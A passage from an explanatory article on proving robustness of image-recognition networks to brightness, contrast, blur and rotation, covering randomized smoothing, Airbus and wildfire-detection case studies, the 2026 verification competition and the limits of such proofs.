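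Gaussian blur meets the condition if we measure its strength by the squared radius, because a blur of strength α followed by one of strength β equals a single blur of strength α + β. The smoothed classifier therefore blurs every picture by a further random amount. Since blur can't be negative, Li and colleagues draw these amounts from an exponential distribution instead of a bell curve. This changes the formula and generally allows a larger certified radius.

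Rotation fails the condition, because turning a picture by 15 degrees twice means interpolating twice, and the result differs slightly from a single turn of 30 degrees. Li and colleagues therefore take a vote over the network's answers on copies of the picture with random noise added to each pixel. This guarantees the same answer for every picture within some Euclidean distance R of the one tested. They do this at many angles, then prove that every rotated picture in between lies within R of a tested one. To measure the gaps between tested angles, the program compares pictures on a much finer grid of angles, which doesn't require running the network.

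### What smoothing achieved on ImageNet

Li and colleagues ran their tests on 500 ImageNet pictures. The table compares certified accuracy with the accuracy that the smoothed classifier and an ordinary network retained when a program searched for harmful settings.

| Change | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, after search | Ordinary, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
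| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, radius up to 6 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation, up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Change of scale, up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness, contrast and blur, smoothing made the classifier far more robust in practice and also provided a proof of robustness. Under the search for the worst setting, the ordinary network did about as well as the smoothed one on rotation and better on changes of scale, probably because the pixel noise used in smoothing makes every picture harder to recognise. However, the comparison may overstate the ordinary network's robustness, because a search can miss the worst setting.

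These guarantees all apply to the smoothed classifier, and the network inside it may still change its answer on individual copies. The guarantees are also statistical, because nobody can calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly. Li and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 random copies per picture and use cautious limits, so that the chance of wrongly certifying a given picture is at most 0.1 per cent. For example, if 90 per cent of the copies receive the leading answer, the calculation uses about 89.7 per cent.

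The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the data show only that p₁ is above about 99.993 per cent, so with σ = 0.2 the radius for brightness can't exceed about 0.76.

Such a certificate takes a lot of computation. At one millisecond per copy, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds. For rotation, the program uses up to 10,000 copies at each tested angle, but stops early when the result is clear.

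A deployed system must also take a vote, since the guarantee doesn't apply to a single run of the network. It can use fewer copies than the certificate requires, but a vote over few copies may pick the wrong class when the probabilities are close. A camera that must react within a fraction of a second may not have time for even a hundred runs.

### Choosing between the methods

Certified accuracies from different methods are not directly comparable. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report 63.6 per cent for their smoothed classifier and 10.6 per cent for DeepG, but DeepG's figure is proven with certainty for a single network without voting. Lines and splitting are the natural choice when a small network has to be used without delay. Smoothing is the only one of these methods that has worked at ImageNet scale, so it suits large networks when there is time for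 voting.

| Method | Kind of guarantee | Networks tested | Transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines around each pixel's curve | Certain, for the network itself | Small, up to six layers | Rotation, shift, shear, scale, with brightness and contrast |
| Splitting with shared proofs | Certain, for the network itself | Small, seven layers of 200 units | Rotation with brightness and contrast |
| Blur with a straight-line kernel | Certain, for the chosen kernels | No test described here; limited by the verifier | Blends of fixed blurs |
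| Image generator | Certain for generated pictures; realism depends on the generator | Small | Any change with enough example pairs, including fog |
| Randomized smoothing | Statistical, for the smoothed classifier | Up to ImageNet classifiers | Brightness, contrast, blur, shift, rotation, scale |

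## What has been proved about practical systems, and how large can they be?

Most of the proofs described so far concern small networks for standard research data. Two teams have applied the same methods to vision networks from industry. One classifies objects on runways for Airbus, and the other detects wildfires for Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company. Both are small, so an annual competition for verifiers gives a better idea of how large a network verifiers can handle.

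### An object classifier for taxiing aircraft

Pilots taxiing an aircraft have to watch for obstacles while managing the aircraft and the flight plan. Airbus is testing neural networks that could help them. One of these networks classifies objects cropped from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights over two years. A program shrinks each cropped image from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 for the network. The network is a prototype, and Airbus does not intend to use it in its products in this form.

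Elboher and colleagues checked brightness shifts of up to 0.5 either way, contrast changes of up to 90 per cent either way, and noise that could change every pixel independently by up to 0.2. The images allowed under noise form a pixel-wise ball. The team placed extra layers for brightness and contrast in front of the network, as described earlier, and ran the Marabou verifier with limits of about six hours per query and 80 hours per image.

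For brightness and noise, the analysis of 48 images ran out of time, so those results cover 1,097 of the 1,145 correctly classified images. The table shows a selection. The undecided cases for noise are calculated from the published counts.

| Allowed change | Images | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 (97.8%) | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.3 | 1,097 | 1,013 (92.3%) | 84 | 0 |
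| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 (87.3%) | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 1,145 | 1,103 (96.3%) | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 1,145 | 839 (73.3%) | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 90% | 1,145 | 241 (21.0%) | 901 | 3 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 (21.4%) | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 (1.3%) | 829 | 254 |

Across all test images, including those the network misclassified, the certified accuracy is about 80 per cent for brightness shifts up to 0.1 and 82 per cent for contrast changes up to 10 per cent. The ordinary accuracy is 85.3 per cent, so small changes of this kind reduce the network's accuracy only slightly.

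The results for large brightness shifts apply less to real camera images than they seem to, because the formulas leave out clipping. The mean pixel value in the study is 0.2585, so a shift of −0.5 takes an average pixel to about −0.24. A real camera would record all such pixels as black, but the network in the proof still receives the differences between them. The 958 proofs for shifts up to 0.5 are valid, but many of the images they cover could never come from a camera. This affects the smallest range much less, although even there the darkest pixels would clip.

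Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Some difference is unavoidable, because the allowed noise includes every brightness shift of the same size. But the gap is very large, with violations on 829 images for noise and 24 for brightness.

These violations also come from a search for the worst combination of pixel changes. Random noise from a camera sensor will rarely produce that combination, so the 829 violations do not mean that ordinary noise of this strength would cause errors on three quarters of the images. Elboher and colleagues find the overall pattern somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce some sensor noise but cannot control the light on an airfield.

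Brightness was also easier to verify. A successful proof took between 70 and 84 seconds on average, depending on the range. For noise, it took about 5 minutes at 0.05 and 31 minutes at 0.1.

### Saving queries by deduction

Elboher and colleagues also allowed brightness and noise to vary together. Six brightness ranges (including zero) and five noise ranges make 30 combinations per image, and checking each one separately would take a long time. They avoided most of this work by using a property they call monotonicity. A violation within one range also exists in every wider range, so a network that is robust over one range is also robust over every narrower one.

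Their program starts with no brightness change and the largest amount of noise. If the verifier finds a violation there, all six combinations with that amount of noise must have violations, so the program moves to the next smaller amount. If the verifier instead proves robustness, every smaller amount of noise is also safe at that brightness range, so the program moves to the next wider range. Each answer settles the rest of a row or column of the grid, so at most ten queries are enough for all 30 combinations if none times out.

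Many noise queries timed out, and a timeout gives no information about other combinations. The program made 13,231 queries, about 12 per image, and deduced the other 59 per cent of the results. Contrast has only one parameter, so the program could repeatedly halve the list of nine ranges to find where the violations begin. This took 3,915 queries, 62 per cent fewer than querying every range.

The same deductions would work with any verifier and any transformation whose ranges lie inside one another. They reduce the number of queries but do not make individual hard queries easier.

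### A stronger fire should not lower confidence

*veriFIRE*, the wildfire-detection project by Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, aimed to prove more than that the network's label stays the same. It published its latest results in June 2026. The system uses an infrared camera on an aircraft. One network picks out suspicious regions, and another gives each region a confidence score that it contains a fire. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises the alarm. The paper describes the system in one passage as under consideration for use on aircraft, and in another describes its networks as already deployed.

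The team verified the network that gives the score. It has 92,481 parameters (the constants that training sets) and takes two images of 25 by 25 pixels, an earlier one without a fire and the current one. To create test cases, a simulator adds an artificial fire signal t to the current image b from a real flight:

current image = b + α · t

The factor α scales the strength of the fire, so α = 1 leaves it unchanged and α = 2 doubles it. The desired property is that the score never falls as α rises.

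Local robustness would not capture this. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5 and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.55 when the fire doubles in strength. The label "fire" stays the same, so the network would pass a robustness check, but an engineer would rightly suspect that it is responding to something other than the fire.

The researchers checked a slightly weaker property, namely that the score for every α between 1 and 2 is at least as high as the score at α = 1. A network could satisfy it even if its score rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and then fell back to 0.7. Checking the full property means comparing the scores at two unknown strengths, which requires running two copies of the network side by side.

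The verifier settled one query for each of 2,011 backgrounds, taking no more than five minutes per query on a single processor core or similar. It proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds (56 per cent) and found that it failed for the other 877 (44 per cent).

The 877 failures are not all missed fires, because any fall in the score counts as a failure, even a small one that leaves the score above the threshold. The published counts do not separate small falls from serious ones. Still, the network often violates a rule that its developers consider natural. They are now examining the violations to find which backgrounds or fire signals cause them, and they use the findings to choose new training examples.

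### Blur from imperfect sensors

The other property concerns blur. A distant new fire is smaller than a pixel, so its appearance depends mostly on how the optics spread its light over neighbouring pixels. Two sensors of the same model may show the same fire differently because of small manufacturing differences.

Four numbers describe the possible appearances: the horizontal and vertical position of the fire within a pixel, the width of the blur, and the intensity of the fire. Together they determine a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which a small auxiliary network calculates. The requirement is:

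for every position, blur width and intensity within the stated ranges, the score is at least the alarm threshold.

Earlier random tests had shown satisfactory detection at the lowest intensity in the range, so the proof attempt checks whether the fires that passed those tests are detectable under all conditions.

| | Stronger fire | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
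| Violated | 877 | 212 |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 |
| Average time for a proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Average time to find a violation | 212 seconds | 44 seconds |

Each blur query ran on graphics processors with a four-hour limit, and 62 per cent of the queries timed out. (The counts add up to 2,011, but another part of the paper gives the number of blur queries as 1,698.) The verifier found most violations in under a minute, while a proof took more than two hours on average. Many of the queries that timed out may therefore concern true properties that the verifier could not prove in time, but this is a guess.

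The published average time over all blur queries, 2,188 seconds, is too low. It matches the other figures only if queries that timed out are counted as taking zero seconds. Counting them as four hours each gives an average of about three hours.

Neither property limits false alarms, so the developers control those separately, through testing rather than proof. They set the alarm threshold using recordings without fires, so that the average false alarm rate stays within the operational limit.

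### The verification competition of 2026

The yearly competition for verifiers began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools in that year's final ranking. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists thirteen. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, won both times.

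The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine violation and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Progress is easiest to see on an old set of queries about ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. When researchers first verified these networks, some queries took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries with a time limit of less than two minutes per query. However, each network has only five inputs and 300 units.

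The next table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on queries about images.

| Network | Parameters | Allowed change | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, for indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| ResNet, for 200 classes of small photographs | 3.6 million | All pixels | 139 | 38 | 23 |
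| ResNets, for 100 classes of small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | All pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Binary networks, for traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | All pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Digit classifier with an image generator | 0.3 to 0.9 million | Shear | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, for CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | All pixels, by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the organisers of each set chose queries that would be useful for a competition. For the ResNets, they removed images for which a simple method succeeds. For the transformers, they also removed images for which an attack had found a violation. The traffic-sign queries come from only nine images, each with five sizes of change.

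### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The largest network in the table has no open queries, while the smallest has the most. A query's difficulty depends heavily on which changes to the image are allowed and on the kind of arithmetic the network uses.

VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers. Some of the queries on it change only one pixel, which barely affects most of the network's units, so the verifier has few cases to separate. The 18 proofs show that a verifier can handle a network of this size without randomized smoothing, at least for some sets of changes. They provide little evidence about everyday robustness, because the published description doesn't give the sizes of the changes or the number of pixels changed in each query.

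The transformers are hard to verify for a different reason. A transformer repeatedly multiplies values that all depend on the image, and it uses exponential functions to weigh them. Methods built for weighted sums and ReLUs do not fit a product of two unknowns, which is also the problem with combining contrast and noise. The transformers in the competition are much simpler than those in use, with two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60 per cent. Even so, 77 of the 200 queries remained open, even though the changes amount to one grey level per pixel, which nobody would notice.

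Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that figure needs confirmation. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, and almost none of the transformer queries have known violations that could expose a false proof.

Verification tools can handle a large network when few of its inputs vary. In one set of queries, a network that generates pictures of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance is joined to another that estimates the distance from the picture. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving 8 and finding violations in 12.

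This is encouraging for brightness and contrast, which have one parameter each. But none of the sets in the table tests a plain brightness change on a large network, so they don't show whether such a proof would succeed for VGG16 over a useful range. The blur results from *veriFIRE* show that four parameters can be too many for a network with fewer than 100,000 constants if the ranges are wide.

### Camera movements and object detection

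MetaRoom is the set closest to everyday variation. It uses dense point clouds scanned from indoor scenes, from which a program can calculate what a camera would record if it moved slightly. The networks recognise 20 kinds of object in colour images of 32 by 56 pixels. For each query, the program calculates the range of values each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier then lets all pixels vary independently within these ranges.

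The 93 proofs out of 100 cover only tiny camera movements, typically a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. If the field of view is 60 degrees, each pixel spans about one degree, so the rotation shifts the picture by roughly a four-thousandth of a pixel. A robot that drives across a room moves its camera far more. Some of the six violations may be images that no camera movement would produce.

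Object detectors need a different specification from classifiers, because they report the position of each object as well as its class. One set in the competition uses a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used detector, on 52-by-52-pixel images. The reduced network divides the image into a 13-by-13 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell. The specification is satisfied if, for every allowed change to the pixels, at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence.

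The winning tool proved this for 66 of 72 queries and left the other six open. However, the requirement is fairly weak. As described, it allows the surviving box to be in the wrong place and allows extra boxes around objects that do not exist, and both errors would matter for a car that must brake for a pedestrian.

### The price of training for proofs

Developers can make proofs easier by preparing for them during training. In certified training, the program calculates a bound on the worst error over all allowed changes to an image, and adjusts the network to lower that bound. A method called MTL-IBP mixes it with the error on images altered by an attack:

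training error = (1 − κ) · error on attacked images + κ · bound on the worst error

The bound comes from interval arithmetic, and κ sets its weight. A larger κ tends to make the network easier to verify but less accurate, because interval bounds are rough and the network has to become simpler to keep them low.

The 2026 competition report gives results for six networks trained this way. After training, α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images on each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

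| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

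Certified networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Yin and colleagues' experiments was 96 per cent accurate. Networks certified for changes of two grey levels are about 84 per cent accurate, and those certified for eight grey levels about 57 per cent. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in design, but a loss of this size would rule out many applications.

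Timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. At two grey levels, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but more than twice as many of its images timed out. If the property held for every image that timed out, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6 per cent, so nobody knows yet which is more robust. The 2,994 timeouts alone, across all six networks, took about 35 days of computing at 1,000 seconds each.

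The competition included 60 queries from these networks, chosen to range from easy to unsolved. The winner settled 38 and the runner-up 33.

The ball is also the wrong target for everyday variation, as explained earlier. The training formula works with any set of changes for which a program can calculate a bound, so developers could use a range of brightness instead. That should reduce accuracy less, because the network would no longer have to resist every possible pattern of pixel changes, but no experiment in the table tests this.

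### What aviation regulators ask for

Aircraft makers need approval from certification authorities before they can use a network in a safety-critical function. Elboher and colleagues (2024) report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published the key elements for certifying neural networks. The agency expected verification to become one accepted way of showing that a network meets the requirements, both after training and after integration into the aircraft. It also noted that verification methods could handle only networks of limited size and a limited range of properties.

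EASA's plans for AI also call for guarantees of stability that are more general than proofs around single images, such as those for the Airbus classifier.

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, contributed test cases using networks that estimate from sensor readings how long a part such as a bearing will last. The properties to be proved include that the estimate is robust to changes of 5 to 40 per cent in some readings, and that it moves in the expected direction when the readings change. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving the property in 45 and finding violations in 17. The networks have at most 262,000 parameters and take at most 800 numbers as input.

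The company's image network is much closer to what a camera system would need, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million input values. Four tools found violations for all six of its queries. The competition report does not describe these queries yet, so it is unclear whether the violations involve everyday changes or arbitrary changes to pixels.

A larger obstacle to certification may be deciding how many proofs are enough. Elboher and colleagues proved robustness to brightness shifts of up to 0.1 for 97.8 per cent of the images they analysed, but they don't say what percentage would be enough. To use such a figure, an authority would have to decide what range of light the camera must handle, which images represent the airports where the aircraft will operate, and what the system should do about the images that fail.

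## What does such a proof leave unproved?

A proof of local robustness covers one image, one range of transformation settings and, usually, a network that calculates without rounding. A deployed system faces new images, real light, several changes at once and the errors of actual hardware. Each difference allows failures that the proof does not rule out, though most of these differences have at least a partial remedy.

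### New pictures

Nobody can prove robustness for every picture a camera will ever take, but proofs on a random sample limit how many pictures are likely to fail. Suppose that for a share p of all pictures, some brightness shift in the range changes the network's answer. The chance that n independently chosen pictures all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of pictures fail, the chance that a random sample of n = 300 contains no failures is 4.9 per cent. So if a verifier proves the property for all 300 pictures, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of pictures fail. The same 3/n limit applies to ordinary tests, but each proof covers a range of settings instead of one. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

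For the Airbus classifier, the verifier found violations on 24 of 1,097 pictures for brightness shifts of up to 0.1. If the pictures were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3 per cent. Cautiously counting the 48 further pictures whose analysis ran out of time as failures gives 72 failures among 1,145 pictures, or 6.3 per cent, and raises the limit to about 7.6 per cent.

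The pictures are probably not independent, because they come from video of 400 flights, and several may show the same vehicle in the same light. In an extreme case, 300 pictures might come from only 10 flights, and all the pictures from a flight might pass or fail together. The sample would then contain 10 independent cases, so 300 successful proofs would give a limit of 26 per cent.

The limit also holds only for the population that the sample represents. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same conditions, but this may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Similarly, proofs on pictures from dry airports give no limit for snowy airports, however many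 pictures the verifier checks.

### Real light and real cameras

Adding the same value to every pixel is a poor model of a change in daylight. Suppose that the light on a scene doubles and the camera stores pixel values through a power curve with exponent 1/2.2, a common approximation:

| | Dark surface | Light surface |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the sensor, before and after | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.80 |
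| Stored pixel value, before and after | 0.35 → 0.48 | 0.66 → 0.90 |
| Increase in the stored value | 0.13 | 0.24 |

No single b produces both increases. But both stored values grow by the same factor, 1.37, so the contrast formula with a reference value of 0 describes this change exactly. The formula is no longer exact where the camera's curve departs from a pure power function or where pixels clip.

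Shadows darken only part of a picture. For a shadow with a fixed outline, let mᵢ be 1 for the pixels inside and 0 for those outside. A shadow of depth s then changes pixel i to

xᵢ · (1 − s · mᵢ)

For a given picture, this is a weighted sum with s as the only unknown, so an added layer can calculate it just as it calculates contrast. The proof covers only that outline, so it no longer applies when the sun or wind moves a tree's shadow.

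Automatic exposure makes a picture's brightness depend on the scene. When a white lorry drives into view, the camera reduces the exposure and everything else gets darker. A proof over a range of exposures covers the darkening, but the lorry makes it a new picture, which needs its own proof.

Engineers can measure a formula's error by photographing the same scene at many exposures and comparing the photographs with the formula's predictions. If no pixel is off by more than β, they can extend the specification to cover all these photographs by allowing each pixel an additional independent change of up to β. This works only if β is small. When every pixel of the Airbus images could change by 0.05, the verifier left about half of the images undecided.

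Where no formula exists, as for snow, a learned image generator can define the allowed pictures, but someone still has to compare its output with real photographs. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which is about software agents, notes that using learned models of the world shifts the work of checking against reality but doesn't remove it. On a scale from 0 to 5 for such models, Dalrymple and colleagues place a trained black-box simulator at level 1 and causal models that human experts have fully audited at level 3. By that standard, a measured camera formula is better than a generator when both are available.

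### Changes that should alter the answer

Certified accuracy excludes pictures that the network misclassifies, but it does not measure whether the network keeps its answer when the answer should change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this failure excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They found that they could change what almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture showed without changing the network's internal values.

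Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used a network whose developers had proved that it classifies at least 87 per cent of handwritten test digits correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. A program altered 100, using the most similar training image of a different digit as a guide, and one of the researchers altered 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

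| | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| People read a different digit | 37% | 88% |
| Network agrees with people | 63% | 12% |

The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label for pictures in which people see another digit.

Training for robustness can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to be robust in this sense were more vulnerable to such changes than ordinary ones. In one test, Tramèr and colleagues used only altered digits that people read differently from the originals. An ordinary network gave the same label as people for 33 per cent of them, while a network trained to resist pixel changes of the same size did so for none. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training set helped, but the robust networks still did worse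 than the ordinary one.

A smaller ball doesn't fully solve the problem. For the ball to be safe, distance would have to match human judgement, so that every picture of the same digit is closer to the original than any picture of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure of distance is as hard as classifying all the pictures correctly.

Named transformations largely avoid this problem. Brightness, gamma and positive contrast changes never reverse which of two pixels is lighter, so they cannot create a new digit. They can only make the existing digit fade or clip, which a person can check by looking at the images at the ends of the range. The exceptions are tasks where the answer depends on brightness, such as deciding whether a traffic light is lit. For these, engineers also need a specification that requires the answer to change.

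### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

A proof for brightness and a proof for contrast do not add up to a proof for both. The two-pixel network from the section on proving robustness shows why. On the picture (0.6, 0.2), its margin is 0.45. Allow brightness shifts b of up to 0.15 either way and contrast factors c from 0.6 to 1.4 around the mean of 0.4. As long as no pixel clips, the margin is

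0.45 − 2 · |b| − 5 · ReLU(0.3 − 0.4c)

| Change | Picture | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.45 |
| Brightness only, b = 0.15 | (0.75, 0.35) | 0.15 |
| Contrast only, c = 0.6 | (0.52, 0.28) | 0.15 |
| Both | (0.67, 0.43) | −0.15 |

Either change alone lowers the margin by at most 0.3, so a verifier can prove separately that the network is robust to each. Applying both lowers the margin by 0.6, which changes the network's answer.

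Adding the separate losses does not give a safe bound on the combined loss either. Suppose the network had another unit, ReLU(b + (1 − c) − 0.45). Its output stays at zero under either change alone, because b is at most 0.15 and 1 − c is at most 0.4. When both are at their limits, the output is 0.1, and a large weight in the next layer could turn that into a loss of any size.

The remedy is to prove robustness to the combined changes directly, using the added layers described earlier. A proof over all pairs of settings also covers each change alone, but it takes more computation and succeeds for fewer pictures. In the ImageNet experiments with randomized smoothing, allowing contrast changes as well as brightness changes lowered certified accuracy from 70.0 to 61.4 per cent.

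### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round after almost every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In standard double precision, a computer working from left to right rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ and gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets 1. Software for neural networks adds thousands of numbers per unit, in an order that depends on the hardware.

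Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute proofs by MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built on mixed-integer programs. They worked in three steps:

1. Dim a picture until MIPVerify can only just prove that small pixel changes leave the answer alone.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed image with the lowest margin.
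3. Change patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, until the actual software gives a different answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two data sets, with five implementations of the same network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. One implementation, which saves time but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Ordinary changes in lighting would rarely produce such a case. The search succeeded only where the image from the second step had a margin of at most 0.00032 in the actual software. One precaution is to accept a proof only if the margin stays well above the likely rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing without a proven limit on the error, and that a malicious designer could enlarge the error by rescaling the scores. The precaution is still sensible for a network that its own developers trained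 and checked. A rigorous solution is to restrict all values to multiples of fixed steps, so that the software and the verifier can compute exactly the same results.

A proof about a network's mathematical description doesn't protect a buyer from a dishonest supplier. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the calculations, and every verifier they tested missed this. Such networks have to be designed deliberately, so we can infer little from them about accidental failures.

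Verifiers can also contain programming errors. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query on a set of vision transformers. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Marabou also produced the Airbus results. Nothing suggests that this fault affected them, but the case shows why a second, independent verifier is useful.

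When no tool can find a violation, a false proof is hard to detect. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained 26 networks with 206 planted violations that the usual searches would miss. A verifier that reports a proof for a query with a planted violation must contain an error. The test exposed errors in the established tools Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 and 2026 competitions. Zhou and colleagues also included ordinary queries so that developers could not assume a violation every time. Kaulen and colleagues report that every query in the set had a violation in the 2025 competition, which makes that set a weaker test of a tool whose developers know this.

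Some verifiers output a proof that a separate program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a checker for formal proofs needs only a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect far more easily than a whole verifier. Zhou and colleagues note that only particular verifiers can produce checkable proofs so far.

Reported violations need checking too. Earlier competitions accepted violations whose inputs were slightly outside the allowed set. If the limit on brightness shifts was 0.1, for example, a shift of 0.10001 might have counted as a violation. One tool could then prove the property while another reported a violation, and both could count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes stricter rules. The input must now lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software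 environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge that rounding also affects their own reference run, so a borderline case could come out differently on another machine.

### Properties that nobody listed

A network can satisfy every property on a list and still fail in a way that the list omits. For example, engineers may prove robustness to changes in brightness, contrast and blur but overlook raindrops on the lens. Training a network to satisfy the listed properties can also make it less robust to other changes. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on noisy images made a network perform much worse under contrast changes.

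This problem is part of a wider dispute about whether proofs can make AI systems safe. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for "guaranteed safe" AI, which combines a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical world model of how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Without a world model, they note, a proof can only relate inputs to outputs. Brightness proofs have this limit because they relate pixels to labels, not to collisions.

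Their programme's answer to the incomplete list is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. Engineers can define a safe distance between cars exactly, though nobody can define what it means to recognise a car in a picture. A requirement to keep that distance applies in rain even if nobody thought of rain when writing it. But the proof then needs a world model that includes rain's effect on the camera, and the same kind of omission can occur in that model.

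Dalrymple and colleagues propose to allow for such errors in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proved property should hold for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, an hour has 108,000 steps. Even if ε is one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is about 90 per cent.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified that the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions. Likewise, no driverless car comes with a proof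 that it won't crash. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. A camera system may no longer match the proof after its lens is scratched, its sensor is replaced or its software is updated, so operators have to keep inspecting it.

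In a comment published with Dickson's article, a reader replies that the article attacks broader claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Proving arbitrary DNA harmless might require simulating whole human bodies, as Dickson says, but Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Similarly, proving that an image recognition network handles a half-stop change in exposure is a more modest goal than proving that its vision is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

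The two positions differ less on perception than they seem to. Dickson expects verification to keep making driverless cars safer, partly through proofs that the car computes on board about its approximate model of its surroundings. The main disagreement is over whether a chain of models can ever support a guarantee about physical outcomes. A brightness proof doesn't depend on the answer, because it doesn't guarantee any physical outcome.

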